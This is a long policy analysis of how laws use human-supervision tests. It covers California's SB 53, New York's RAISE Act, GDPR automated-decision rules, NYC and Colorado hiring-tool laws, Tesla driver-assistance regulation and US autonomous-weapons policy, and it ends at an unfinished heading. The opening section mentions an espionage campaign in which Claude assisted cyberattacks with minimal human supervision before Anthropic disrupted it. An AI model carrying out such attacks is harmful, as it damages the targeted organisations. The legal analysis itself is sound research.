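The Assembly committee's *SB 1047* (2024) analyzed SB 1047 before the vote, and Governor Gavin Newsom later vetoed the bill. The espionage campaign would easily have met the cyberattack provision in the July 2025 version of SB 53, because Claude at least assisted, but the harm threshold would still have applied. An Illinois General Assembly bill that preceded the final law also listed cyberattacks separately, without a supervision condition.

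California legislators changed the bill between July and September 2025. When it returned to the committee on September 11, the chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it had been "substantially amended" on the Assembly floor, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributes the narrower bill to "opposition concerns" and lists "narrowing and refining various definitions" among the changes, but does not explain why the supervision condition now covered cyberattacks. The trade associations' letter quoted in the analysis is mostly about company size, modified models, trade secrets and penalties.

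The drafters probably wanted to separate what a model does from what a person does with it. A prosecutor can charge someone who directs an attack, but cannot charge a model that attacks on its own. The definition refers to conduct that would be a crime "if the conduct had been committed by a human", which suggests they had this gap in mind.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from New York. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025), as legislators first passed it, attributed harm inflicted by "an intervening human actor" to the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in causing the harm, the person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could have prevented or reduced the harm. The earlier Illinois bill had a similar provision. New York's final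 law omits this rule but still allows a large developer to argue that somebody else was responsible.

California's committee gave a different reason. Its staff cited an expert group convened by the governor, which had advised concentrating on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what earlier technologies such as search engines created. The staff argued that frontier models can commit crimes in new ways because of their "ability to operate with minimal or no human prompting". Neither the July nor the September analysis includes the argument that criminal law already deals adequately with people who misuse models.

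The enacted text does not separate the two consistently either. Building a chemical weapon is already a crime, yet the law covers a model that helps someone do it. SB 53's findings also mention catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions", with AI-enabled hacking among the examples. Criminal law can punish an attacker, but it does not require a developer to test its model before release, and it is of limited use against a foreign state-sponsored group that prosecutors cannot reach.

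The September analysis repeats the July explanation of the listed dangers almost word for word, including the example of a model that writes malicious software. But by September, the definition no longer covered cases where a person directed the use of such software. The staff may have seen the new condition as a minor refinement, even though it excluded a large class of cyberattacks.

The states' agreement is weak evidence that the condition is sound, because they did not arrive at it independently. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act or replace its whole text with California's law. Hochul and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, then agreed on a compromise that adopted much of the California text. Crowell & Moring also describe California's law as a model for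 Illinois's law.

### What "meaningful" leaves undecided

Neither California nor New York defines "meaningful". Courts and regulators have interpreted similar words in laws on automated decisions, but those laws usually concern an employer or public body reviewing decisions about individuals, not an attacker supervising a crime.

The laws do not specify whose supervision counts. If the user's does, as seems natural, a criminal can keep an attack outside the definition by supervising it well. The developer's staff might count too. Anthropic's investigators detected and disrupted the espionage campaign, which is human intervention in the ordinary sense. If that were enough, a developer could argue that any attack it noticed and tried to stop fell outside the definition. A court would probably reject this argument, since accepting it would exclude cases in which the developer acted too late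 to prevent the harm.

The statutes also do not specify whether to judge supervision over a whole operation or only during the act that caused the damage. An operator might approve the choice of target on Monday and then leave the model alone until Friday. If the model causes $1 billion in damage on Wednesday night, the operator meaningfully oversaw the plan but not the act. The "single incident" requirement suggests judging supervision during the act.

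An operator may also approve steps without understanding them. Some of these cases would have been easier to decide under the wording before the final amendments, because someone who approves three commands out of a thousand has clearly intervened to a "limited" extent, regardless of the quality of the approvals. The enacted wording requires someone to judge that quality, and the developer does so first, often within 72 hours.

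California has no regular process for clarifying what meaningful supervision requires. Its Department of Technology must recommend updates to three definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, but those definitions determine only which models and developers the law covers. New York has given rulemaking authority to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so it may be the first of the two states to explain the requirement.

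## What happened when automated-decision laws used a human-involvement test

Laws on automated decisions made coverage depend on human involvement long before frontier AI laws did. The EU has had a rule of this kind since its 1995 Data Protection Directive, and the UK and several American governments have since tried other wordings. These laws cover decisions about individuals, such as who gets a loan or a job interview. They rarely affect the coding agent with production credentials, but they do apply to the recruitment agent that ranks applicants and drafts rejection emails for a recruiter to approve.

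### "Solely" automated decisions in the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats this as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes the right. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorizes it or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must normally be able to ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

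Article 22 therefore applies only when human involvement is missing, and it then lets the person affected by the decision demand that involvement. An employer whose agent rejects applicants by itself needs one of the three legal grounds, must give applicants meaningful information about the agent's logic, and must provide human intervention on request. If a recruiter makes each decision, the employer has none of these duties under Article 22 but must still comply with the rest of the GDPR.

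The word "solely" leaves open how much a person has to do. One of the GDPR's recitals gives the example of online recruiting "without any human intervention", which might suggest that a single click by a recruiter is enough to avoid the article. The EU's data protection authorities rejected that reading in guidelines adopted in 2018. Under the guidelines, token involvement does not count, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

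### The SCHUFA ruling

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, dealt with a different way around the word "solely". SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives lenders a score for how likely a person is to repay. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

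If the court had accepted SCHUFA's argument, nobody would have had to explain the score, because SCHUFA would have made no decision and the lender generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The court saw a gap in legal protection and a risk that companies would circumvent Article 22. It ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the result.

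The court reasoned that the word "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score, and that the calculation is automated profiling. It also found that the calculation significantly affects the applicant because, according to the German court that referred the case, a score that was too low led banks to refuse the loan "in almost all cases".

Before the ruling, a company could argue that Article 22 did not apply because a person had taken the final step. Now courts also consider how much that person relied on an earlier automated step. If a loan officer nearly always follows a credit score, signing every refusal does not exempt the score from Article 22.

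The ruling does not define how strong the reliance must be. Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law blog, notes that the outcome depended on a factual finding about how banks use scores. If loan officers had approved a third of the applicants with low scores, the court might have decided differently. A person relying on the ruling may therefore need evidence of how often reviewers depart from the system's output, and usually only the company has that evidence.

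It is also unclear how far the ruling extends beyond credit agencies. The court was concerned about three-party situations, in which one company calculates the score and another party makes the final decision. An employer that built and ran its own recruitment agent could argue that this concern does not apply, because it can explain its own ranking. However, the ranking could determine the outcome just as strongly. According to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*, Hamburg's data protection commissioner applied the ruling to AI on the day it came out, because AI systems, like credit agencies, often prepare decisions.

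Article 22 may still change, because the European Commission has proposed amending it as part of a wider revision of EU data law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's later *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text from the member states appeared to drop the change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states agreed on their position on October 21. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that they must now negotiate with the European Parliament.

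### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

The UK inherited Article 22 when it left the EU and rewrote it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new wording, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The government can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

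Under this wording, a recruiter who approves rejection emails without opening the applications would probably not be meaningfully involved. The reference to profiling leads to a result similar to the SCHUFA ruling, because it is harder to say that a recruiter made the decision if they relied heavily on the agent's ranking.

Parliament also relaxed the rules for solely automated decisions. Companies can now make most of them without meeting one of the three grounds in the EU's version, as long as they inform the people affected and let them comment, get human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

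The newer rule gives companies less reason to add a nominal reviewer. Under the older rule, an employer without a suitable legal ground could not automate its rejections, so it had a strong incentive to put a person in the process. Now it can automate them openly and handle the appeals. But more applicants may receive a decision that no person has considered, and they have to complain before a person reviews it.

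### New York City's definition

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* provides the best evidence of what happens when a law's coverage depends on how an employer uses a tool. The law applies to "automated employment decision tools" that screen candidates for jobs or promotion. An employer may use one only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

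The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = selection rate for a group ÷ selection rate for the most selected group

In the city's own example, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the ratio for women is 0.979. The law does not set a minimum ratio, but under a rule of thumb in federal discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign that the process may be discriminatory.

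The council's text covers tools that employers use "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". In ordinary English, that would include a ranking that helps a recruiter choose. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) gave the phrase a much narrower meaning in its final rule. An employer is covered only if it does one of the following:

- relies solely on the tool's output, with no other factors;
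- gives the output more weight than any other criterion;
- uses the output to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human decisions.

A recruiter's approval at the end does not exempt an employer under this rule. In one example from the city, a company uses a tool only to screen résumés early on and still needs an audit. The rule depends on how much weight the employer gives the tool's output. The law does not apply if the recruitment agent's ranking counts for 30%, work experience for 30% and an interview for 40%, but it does apply if the ranking's share rises to 50%.

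*Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, criticizes this mixture of technical and organizational criteria. Two employers could use identical models, and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether it needs one, and the law has no formal procedure for challenging that decision.

### The search for audits at 391 employers

For *Null Compliance*, researchers trained 155 Cornell University students to search for audits and notices as a job seeker would. The researchers drew 391 employers at random from a list of 511, mostly companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates. Between October 24 and November 9, 2023, about four months after the city began enforcing the law, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking at its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers then checked the students' findings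 and emailed employers to ask about any audits or notices the students had not found.

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs in the city | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Eleven employers had posted both an audit and a notice. That number is low for a city where many large companies probably use such tools, but it doesn't show how many employers broke the law, because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one. The researchers call this problem "null compliance".

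They list seven possible explanations. The employer may not use such a tool, may not know about the law or may have decided that its tool is out of scope. It may still be looking for an auditor, or it may have completed an audit and kept the results private. It may have sent notices by email or post, which the students would not have seen because they did not apply for jobs. Or it may have put the documents somewhere hard to find. Only the decision that a tool is out of scope involves the definition, and that decision may be correct.

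The employers' replies are some evidence about the definition. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in the city. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also reported that some employers were avoiding the tools. An employer that stops using a tool has no audit to publish and is not evading the law.

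The replies do not show how many of the 23 used a ranking tool but gave it just too little weight to be covered. Some employers seemed to misunderstand the rule. They told applicants that they did not rely solely on automated tools, which is not enough to put a tool out of scope. Another published an audit with a disclaimer that its tool was not covered.

Employers also had reasons to withhold audits that were unrelated to human involvement. A poor result could help an applicant sue for discrimination, which could cost the employer far more than a fine. Of the 386 impact ratios the researchers found in published audits, only nine were below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market had impact ratios below that level and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

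The study's sample covers mostly professional jobs and only the law's first months. More audits appeared later, and Gerchick and colleagues (2025), who searched for every audit they could find, collected 116 that were public by early November 2024. That total is not comparable with the 18 in the earlier study, because the earlier study sampled employers. It also does not measure what share of the employers that needed an audit had one.

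### The State Comptroller's audit

As the regulator, the DCWP should be able to find out what the students could not. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of its enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized both how the DCWP handled complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews.

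In the clearest example, the DCWP found one compliance problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance among the same companies, according to AI Audits USA, a website about these audits. A company can account for more than one instance, so this does not mean that 17 companies broke the law. But the difference suggests that the DCWP's count was low partly because of how it checked for problems.

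The DCWP had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to a newsletter from the Comptroller reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Like the students, the city could not tell whether such an employer was covered without asking what tools the employer used and how much weight it gave them. *Null Compliance* found that the law relied on complaints and gave the DCWP no power to investigate proactively, while applicants who receive no notice seldom know they have anything to complain about.

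The DCWP agreed to most of the audit's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells bias audits, so it benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

Together, the study and the audit show that when a law's scope depends on facts inside a company, outsiders have difficulty detecting evasion. Neither shows that employers added reviewers or adjusted weights to escape the law. A definition based on something easier to observe, such as whether the employer uses any ranking software, would make evasion easier to detect, though an employer could still hide the software.

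### California's conditions for human involvement

California's privacy regulator, the CPPA, made human involvement the central test in its regulations on automated decision-making, which received final approval in September 2025. The regulations cover technology that processes personal information and uses computation to "replace" or "substantially replace" human decision-making. A business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement.

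Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, quotes the three conditions for that involvement. The reviewer must:

- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyze the output, along with any other information relevant to the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

A recruiter who approves rejection emails without opening the applications fails the second condition, so the technology is covered. From January 1, 2027, the employer will have to give notice before using it, explain on request how it was used, and in some cases let applicants opt out.

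The conditions seem to apply to each decision separately. If the recruiter carefully reads only the 20 top-ranked of 400 files, those reviews probably do not take the other 380 decisions outside the regulations.

An earlier CPPA draft also covered technology that a business used to "substantially facilitate human decisionmaking". This would probably have covered the agent even if the recruiter had read all 400 files with the ranking at hand. The agency dropped that wording in 2025, and Faegre Drinker links the narrower version to broad criticism of the draft. The National Law Review concludes that a company can use the same technology and avoid the compliance work if people are sufficiently involved.

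The agency also removed references to artificial intelligence from the regulations. One commenter feared that companies would claim their algorithms were "actually AI" and therefore exempt. The agency disagreed because the definition covers any technology that replaces human decision-making. This is an advantage of the approach, since a company can't avoid the definition by relabeling or redesigning its software without also changing what people do.

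### Colorado's test of influence

Colorado chose a broader test in *Senate Bill 26-189*, which Governor Jared Polis signed on May 14, 2026. It replaced the state's earlier AI law, whose main duties had not yet taken effect. The new law covers technology that a company uses to "materially influence" a consequential decision, such as one about a job, loan, home or medical treatment. The output must be more than a minimal factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count.

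The recruitment agent therefore falls under the law even if the recruiter reads every file, provided its ranking affects who gets the job. The employer must tell applicants that it uses such technology, which it can do with a prominent public notice. If the employer rejects an applicant, it has 30 days to describe the decision and the agent's part in it. The applicant can then ask how to correct inaccurate personal data and request "meaningful human review", which the employer must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable".

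The law's definition of that review is stricter than California's conditions in some ways. The reviewer must have relevant training and the authority to override the decision, and must consider the available primary evidence, which for a job applicant would include the application. The reviewer must also understand the main factors behind the output and must not "default to the system output".

California uses its conditions for human involvement to determine whether its rules apply. A poor review there means that the employer was covered all along and should have given notice before the decision. Colorado uses its definition to set out what an applicant is owed, so it can treat a poor review as a violation in itself.

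The new law drops the old one's requirements that companies have risk management programs and carry out annual impact assessments, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189 Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*. Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, and until 2030 companies will usually have 60 days to correct a violation before enforcement. It applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) noted in May that a pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it.

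### Two repairs and what they cost

Legislators can fix a weak human-involvement test by defining genuine involvement, as the UK and California have done, or by also covering systems that only influence decisions, as Colorado has. The table compares how the tests treat the recruitment agent in two situations. In the first, the recruiter approves rejections without opening the files. In the second, a trained recruiter with the power to disagree reads every file and treats the ranking as one factor among several.

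| Law | When it applies | Approval without reading | Careful review of every file |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR after SCHUFA | The automated output determines the decision | Probably covered | Probably not covered |
| UK Act of 2025 | No meaningful human involvement | Probably covered | Probably not covered |
| New York City | The output is the only or heaviest factor, or overrules other conclusions | Covered | Covered only if the ranking has the most weight |
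| California | No reviewer meets the three conditions | Covered | Not covered |
| Colorado | The output is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome | Covered | Probably covered |

All five tests can cover a system when the recruiter merely clicks to approve its output, so a well-drafted or well-interpreted supervision test need not exempt a system because of nominal review. The laws differ mainly on whether they cover systems whose output a person reviews carefully. The argument for exempting those systems is that a qualified person has considered the applicant, which these laws were meant to ensure. The exemption also rewards employers for paying for real review.

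A recruiter who reviews 400 files this way, at ten minutes each, needs about 67 hours, and the employer bought the agent to save much of that time. Regulators cannot tell from job titles and written policies whether reviewers analyzed the files, so they need records of what reviewers saw, how long they took and how often they disagreed with the system. Experiments on reviewers have tested the separate question of whether a reviewer who meets the conditions catches more errors.

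Even careful reviewers can miss some problems, however the law defines involvement. An agent might consistently rank applicants from one neighborhood a few places too low, and a recruiter reading one file at a time may never see the pattern. If the recruiter's review exempts the agent from the automated-decision law, applicants lose the notice that might have led somebody to investigate, although discrimination law still applies.

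An influence test would cover this agent, but it would also cover many harmless tools unless legislators excluded them. Colorado's law lists 14 kinds of technology that are not automated decision-making, including calculators, firewalls and spell-checkers. It also excludes many tools that only summarize or organize information for a person to review. An employer could therefore try to avoid the law by replacing the agent's ranking with a short summary of each application. A summary that left out an applicant's most important qualification could do as much harm as a low ranking, and lawyers would have to argue about whether it contained an "inference" that influenced the outcome.

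Replacing a human-involvement test with an influence test can also fail if the threshold for influence is set too high. New York City's council wrote "substantially assist", which sounds like an influence test, but the city's rule then limited the phrase to tools that outweigh every other factor. Colorado's attorney general may make rules on what "materially influence" means, including presumptions and examples, and these could make the test easier to apply or much narrower.

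Under an influence test, employers gain less from reviewing decisions carefully, because they have to send the same notices either way. The regulator also has more companies to watch. Colorado's legislature set aside $46,190 for the attorney general's department to carry out the law in the budget year that began in July 2026, assuming the work would need less than half of one full-time employee.

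## Supervised driving systems and supervised weapons

Well before companies sold software agents, carmakers and armed forces had to classify machines that act while a person watches. California does not classify a car as an "autonomous vehicle" if it needs a driver to watch it, but US military policy classifies a weapon that picks its own targets as an "autonomous weapon system" even if an operator is watching and can stop it.

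### The line between Level 2 and Level 3

The usual scale for cars comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard better known as J3016. Its six levels depend on who performs the "dynamic driving task", which includes steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and responding to events. At Level 2, the system steers and controls the speed, but the driver must watch the road and correct the system's mistakes. At Level 3, the system performs the whole task under certain conditions, and the driver may look away but must take over when the system signals. A Level 4 system can also bring the car to a safe stop by itself, and a Level 5 system can do all this wherever a person could drive.

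PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout for the public, reproduces SAE's plain-language version of its driving automation levels. Up to Level 2 "you are driving", even with your feet off the pedals and your hands off the wheel, but from Level 3 "you are not driving", even if you are in the driver's seat.

The levels describe the role that the system's design gives the driver, regardless of what the driver actually does, so a Level 2 car remains Level 2 even if its driver falls asleep. In SAE International's example, a person who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver and is neglecting that role.

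The levels also do not measure how difficult a manoeuvre the system can perform. A Level 2 car and a Level 4 car may both turn left across oncoming traffic without help. They differ in whether the driver or the system is responsible for noticing a cyclist. A manufacturer can therefore keep a very capable system at Level 2 by designing it to need a driver who watches the road, and may have good reason to do so if the system still makes rare but serious mistakes.

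### Why Tesla did not need a testing permit

California has required permits for testing autonomous vehicles on public roads for more than a decade. The statute behind the permits excludes driver assistance that cannot drive "without the active control or monitoring of a human operator", as Tesla (2025) quoted it to the state's Public Utilities Commission. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) repeated the exclusion in its testing rules, and the old wording is still visible in the marked-up text of its *Express Terms* (2026).

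Those rules also said that a car was still an autonomous test vehicle if the manufacturer put an employee in it to monitor it. A company testing a Level 4 prototype with a safety driver therefore needed a permit, while a customer supervising a Level 2 Tesla did not. Both cars had a person in the driver's seat who was supposed to watch the road and take over at any moment, but the rule depended on whether the technology could drive without that person.

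Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) can follow a route, steer, change lanes and park, but Tesla requires the driver to supervise it. When Tesla extended the software to city streets, it told the DMV that this "does not make it autonomous under the DMV's definition", according to a letter quoted by the motoring site Muscle Cars and Trucks. The DMV accepted this at first, but in January 2022 Hawkins reported in The Verge that it was "revisiting" its decision not to regulate the software. More than 60 companies held testing permits at the time.

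Permit holders had to report every time someone switched off the autonomous mode, even as a routine precaution. When a Tesla customer grabbed the wheel because FSD was drifting towards a parked truck, no one filed such a report. California's DMV has since dropped the requirement to report every switch-off because it gave little insight into safety, as its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains. Permit holders now report system failures that make a test driver take over.

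An article on Robohub, a robotics site, argued that the testing rules did apply to FSD. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had said the public beta was necessary because the company could not test every condition internally. Tesla also warned participants that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time" and told them to be ready to act immediately, which is close to how California law describes a test driver's job. This evidence is persuasive about what Tesla was developing, but the statute's exclusion depends on what a system can do, and FSD could not drive safely without someone watching.

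California's DMV adopted new rules on April 28, 2026, according to Reuters' *California adopts new rules allowing manufacturers to test and deploy heavy-duty autonomous* (2026). The new rules drop the separate exclusion for driver assistance, a change listed in the DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025). The DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines an autonomous vehicle as one "capable or designed with the goal of" operating at Levels 3 to 5. To decide whether a car qualifies, the department may use the manufacturer's demonstrations, other agencies' reports and news coverage, so it does not have to accept the manufacturer's label.

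The phrase "designed with the goal of" could cover a system that needs supervision today if its maker is working towards removing the driver. But the same definition requires the vehicle to be capable of operating without monitoring, and a department's regulation cannot override a statute, so an ordinary Level 2 system probably still needs no permit.

The dispute has since moved to paid rides. Tesla runs a service in California in which employees drive passengers while supervising FSD. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, asked the Public Utilities Commission to make such services file the quarterly reports required of autonomous vehicles that carry passengers with a driver present. Tesla replied that this would conflate two technologies, produce data of little value and discourage carriers from using a safety feature. It accepted driver training and advance notice to passengers, and pointed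 out that federal regulators already collect reports of serious Level 2 crashes.

Both companies have a commercial interest in the answer. Tesla's objection is sound if the reports are meant to show how well cars drive without people. If they are meant to protect passengers, the case for excluding supervised cars depends on how well their drivers supervise them.

### What crash investigators found about attention

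The best evidence on that question comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that can order vehicle recalls. It investigated Autopilot, an older Level 2 system from Tesla that combines cruise control with automatic steering. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) covers 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. Investigators set aside 489 of them because the data were insufficient, another driver was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was unrelated. They sorted the rest into three groups:

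| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to respond to | 211 |
| The car lost grip on a wet or slippery road | 145 |
| The driver switched off the automatic steering, apparently without meaning to | 111 |

Thirteen of the frontal crashes were fatal, killing 14 people. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) includes 109 frontal crashes for which investigators could determine how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for more than ten seconds in 19 of those 59. In 135 incidents with usable records, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

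These drivers had passed Tesla's engagement checks, so a company relying on those checks would have recorded them as supervising the car, although many were evidently not watching the road.

In a different failure, the unintended steering override, a driver nudged the wheel hard enough to turn off the automatic steering, but the cruise control kept the car moving at speed. In the more detailed part of the analysis, 43 of 55 such cars crashed within five seconds. NHTSA blamed a combination of disengaged drivers and the system's design. People cannot supervise a system well if they do not know which parts of the task it is performing.

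NHTSA also compared Autopilot with rival Level 2 systems and called Tesla "an industry outlier". When drivers tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched off its automated steering, while the rival systems paused and resumed automatically. NHTSA added that the name "Autopilot" might lead drivers to trust the system too much. The comparison suggests that a system's design affects how well people supervise it, and that rules can address that design as well as whether a driver is present.

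Crash files include the occasions when supervision failed but leave out those when an alert driver corrected the car, so they cannot show how often drivers paid attention or whether Autopilot was more dangerous than ordinary driving. NHTSA did not rely on a simple comparison of crash rates, partly because Tesla's data had gaps. Tesla mostly received crash data when an airbag or similar device had deployed, and airbags deploy in only about 18% of crashes reported to police. The files do show that many serious crashes happened while a driver had the duty and the time to prevent them.

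### The December 2023 recall and its aftermath

On December 12, 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles after conceding that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update that made warnings more prominent, added checks when drivers turned on automatic steering, and suspended access for those who repeatedly failed to pay attention, according to Teslarati, a news site that covers Tesla.

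NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and opened another the same day into whether the update worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes after the recall and notes that part of the remedy was optional and easy for drivers to reverse. In May, the agency told Tesla that it could not find a difference between the warnings before and after the update, Fortune (2024) reported. By January 2026, Tesla had updated almost 99% of the recalled vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), but that figure does not show whether the remedy works.

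NHTSA has since turned its attention to FSD. In October 2025, it began examining 2.88 million vehicles after reports that the software had run red lights and driven against traffic. There were 58 reports, involving 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2025). In March 2026, the agency upgraded a separate investigation into crashes in poor visibility to an "engineering analysis", a stage that typically precedes a recall, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). In June, it opened another investigation after a Tesla hit a house and killed a resident. The driver told sheriff's deputies that a driver assistance system was on, as TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026) reports.

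The visibility investigation concerns the warnings the system gives the supervising driver. In the crashes that NHTSA (2026) reviewed, FSD either did not detect that glare, dust or similar conditions had impaired its cameras, or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. It had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. More attentive drivers would help, but they would not fix the system's failure to detect when its cameras are impaired.

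Federal defect law applied to Tesla's supervised systems throughout, and in December 2025 California's DMV demanded that Tesla stop using misleading names for them, as SlashGear's *California Demands Tesla Stop Calling Its Cars 'Self-Driving'* recounts. But defect law mostly takes effect after a defect has appeared, whereas a testing permit applies before the car is on the road. In August 2021, NHTSA began the investigation that led to the Autopilot recall, which came more than two years later.

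### Rules written for supervised systems

Other regulators have responded by writing requirements specifically for supervised systems. UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers "driver control assistance systems", which correspond roughly to Level 2. Countries that apply the regulation, including the EU's member states, use it to decide whether a manufacturer may sell such a system. The United States is not a party to the agreement behind the regulation.

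The regulation treats the driver as responsible and requires the manufacturer to make that responsibility realistic. The system must monitor whether the driver's hands and eyes are on the task, and warn the driver with increasing insistence if they are not. If the driver does not respond, it must bring the car to a controlled stop. Drivers who repeatedly fail to engage lose access to the system for the rest of the journey. The driver must be able to override the system at any time, and the system must recognise the limits of the conditions it can handle.

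Manufacturers also have duties unrelated to the driver's attention. They must show approval authorities how the system performs in audits, on test tracks and on public roads, and report safety problems once customers are using it. They may not market it in a way that overstates what it can do.

China is moving in the same direction. In March 2025, three people died in a Xiaomi car whose driver had been using driver assistance until seconds before the collision. The next month, officials told carmakers to stop advertising such features as autonomous driving. In September, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a draft mandatory standard for "combined driver assistance", with a proposed start date of January 1, 2027. The draft would require cars to detect when drivers take their hands off the wheel or their eyes off the road, warn them, and temporarily withhold the feature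 from those who do not respond. It would also set driving tests for the system.

Under both sets of rules, whether a driver is watching determines which requirements apply, but a supervised system still has to meet some. This answers much of the objection to a category for supervised systems. Developing such rules took a long time, though. SAE published its first levels in 2014, and Regulation 171 came into force ten years later.

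### Autonomous weapons with an operator watching

The US Department of Defense faced a similar choice in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". The definition includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, is intended to engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

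| What the operator does | Category | Extra approval by senior officials |
|---|---|---|
| Selects each target or specific group of targets | Semi-autonomous | No, unless the weapon also has an autonomous mode |
| Watches, and can stop an engagement | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Yes, except for certain defensive uses |
| Activates the weapon and leaves it to select targets | Autonomous | Yes, except for some non-lethal uses against objects |

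The Phalanx gun on US warships shows why a supervised weapon can still count as autonomous. In its automatic mode, it can detect an incoming missile, classify it as a threat and fire, and an operator has only seconds to intervene. The directive calls such weapons autonomous but exempts them from the extra approval when they defend crewed ships or bases against objects such as missiles. The drafters wrote an explicit exemption for a particular use instead of building it into the definition.

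The exception for semi-autonomous weapons does not cover a weapon with a mode in which it is designed to select targets itself, even if that mode is switched off. The rule therefore uses the capability reading of a supervision test. Under the same test, a coding agent would count as autonomous if the user could turn off its approval prompt.

The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons. Both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and both need realistic testing and trained operators. A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed aircraft must not select new targets if it loses contact with its operator. Requiring a person's approval exempts the developer from one layer of review, but not from the others.

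Even so, an operator who has to authorise an attack may have little real control. In March 2003, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members, after the system classified the aircraft as an incoming missile. A British military inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They were paying attention, but had too little time and information to discover the mistake.

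### Software that only recommends targets

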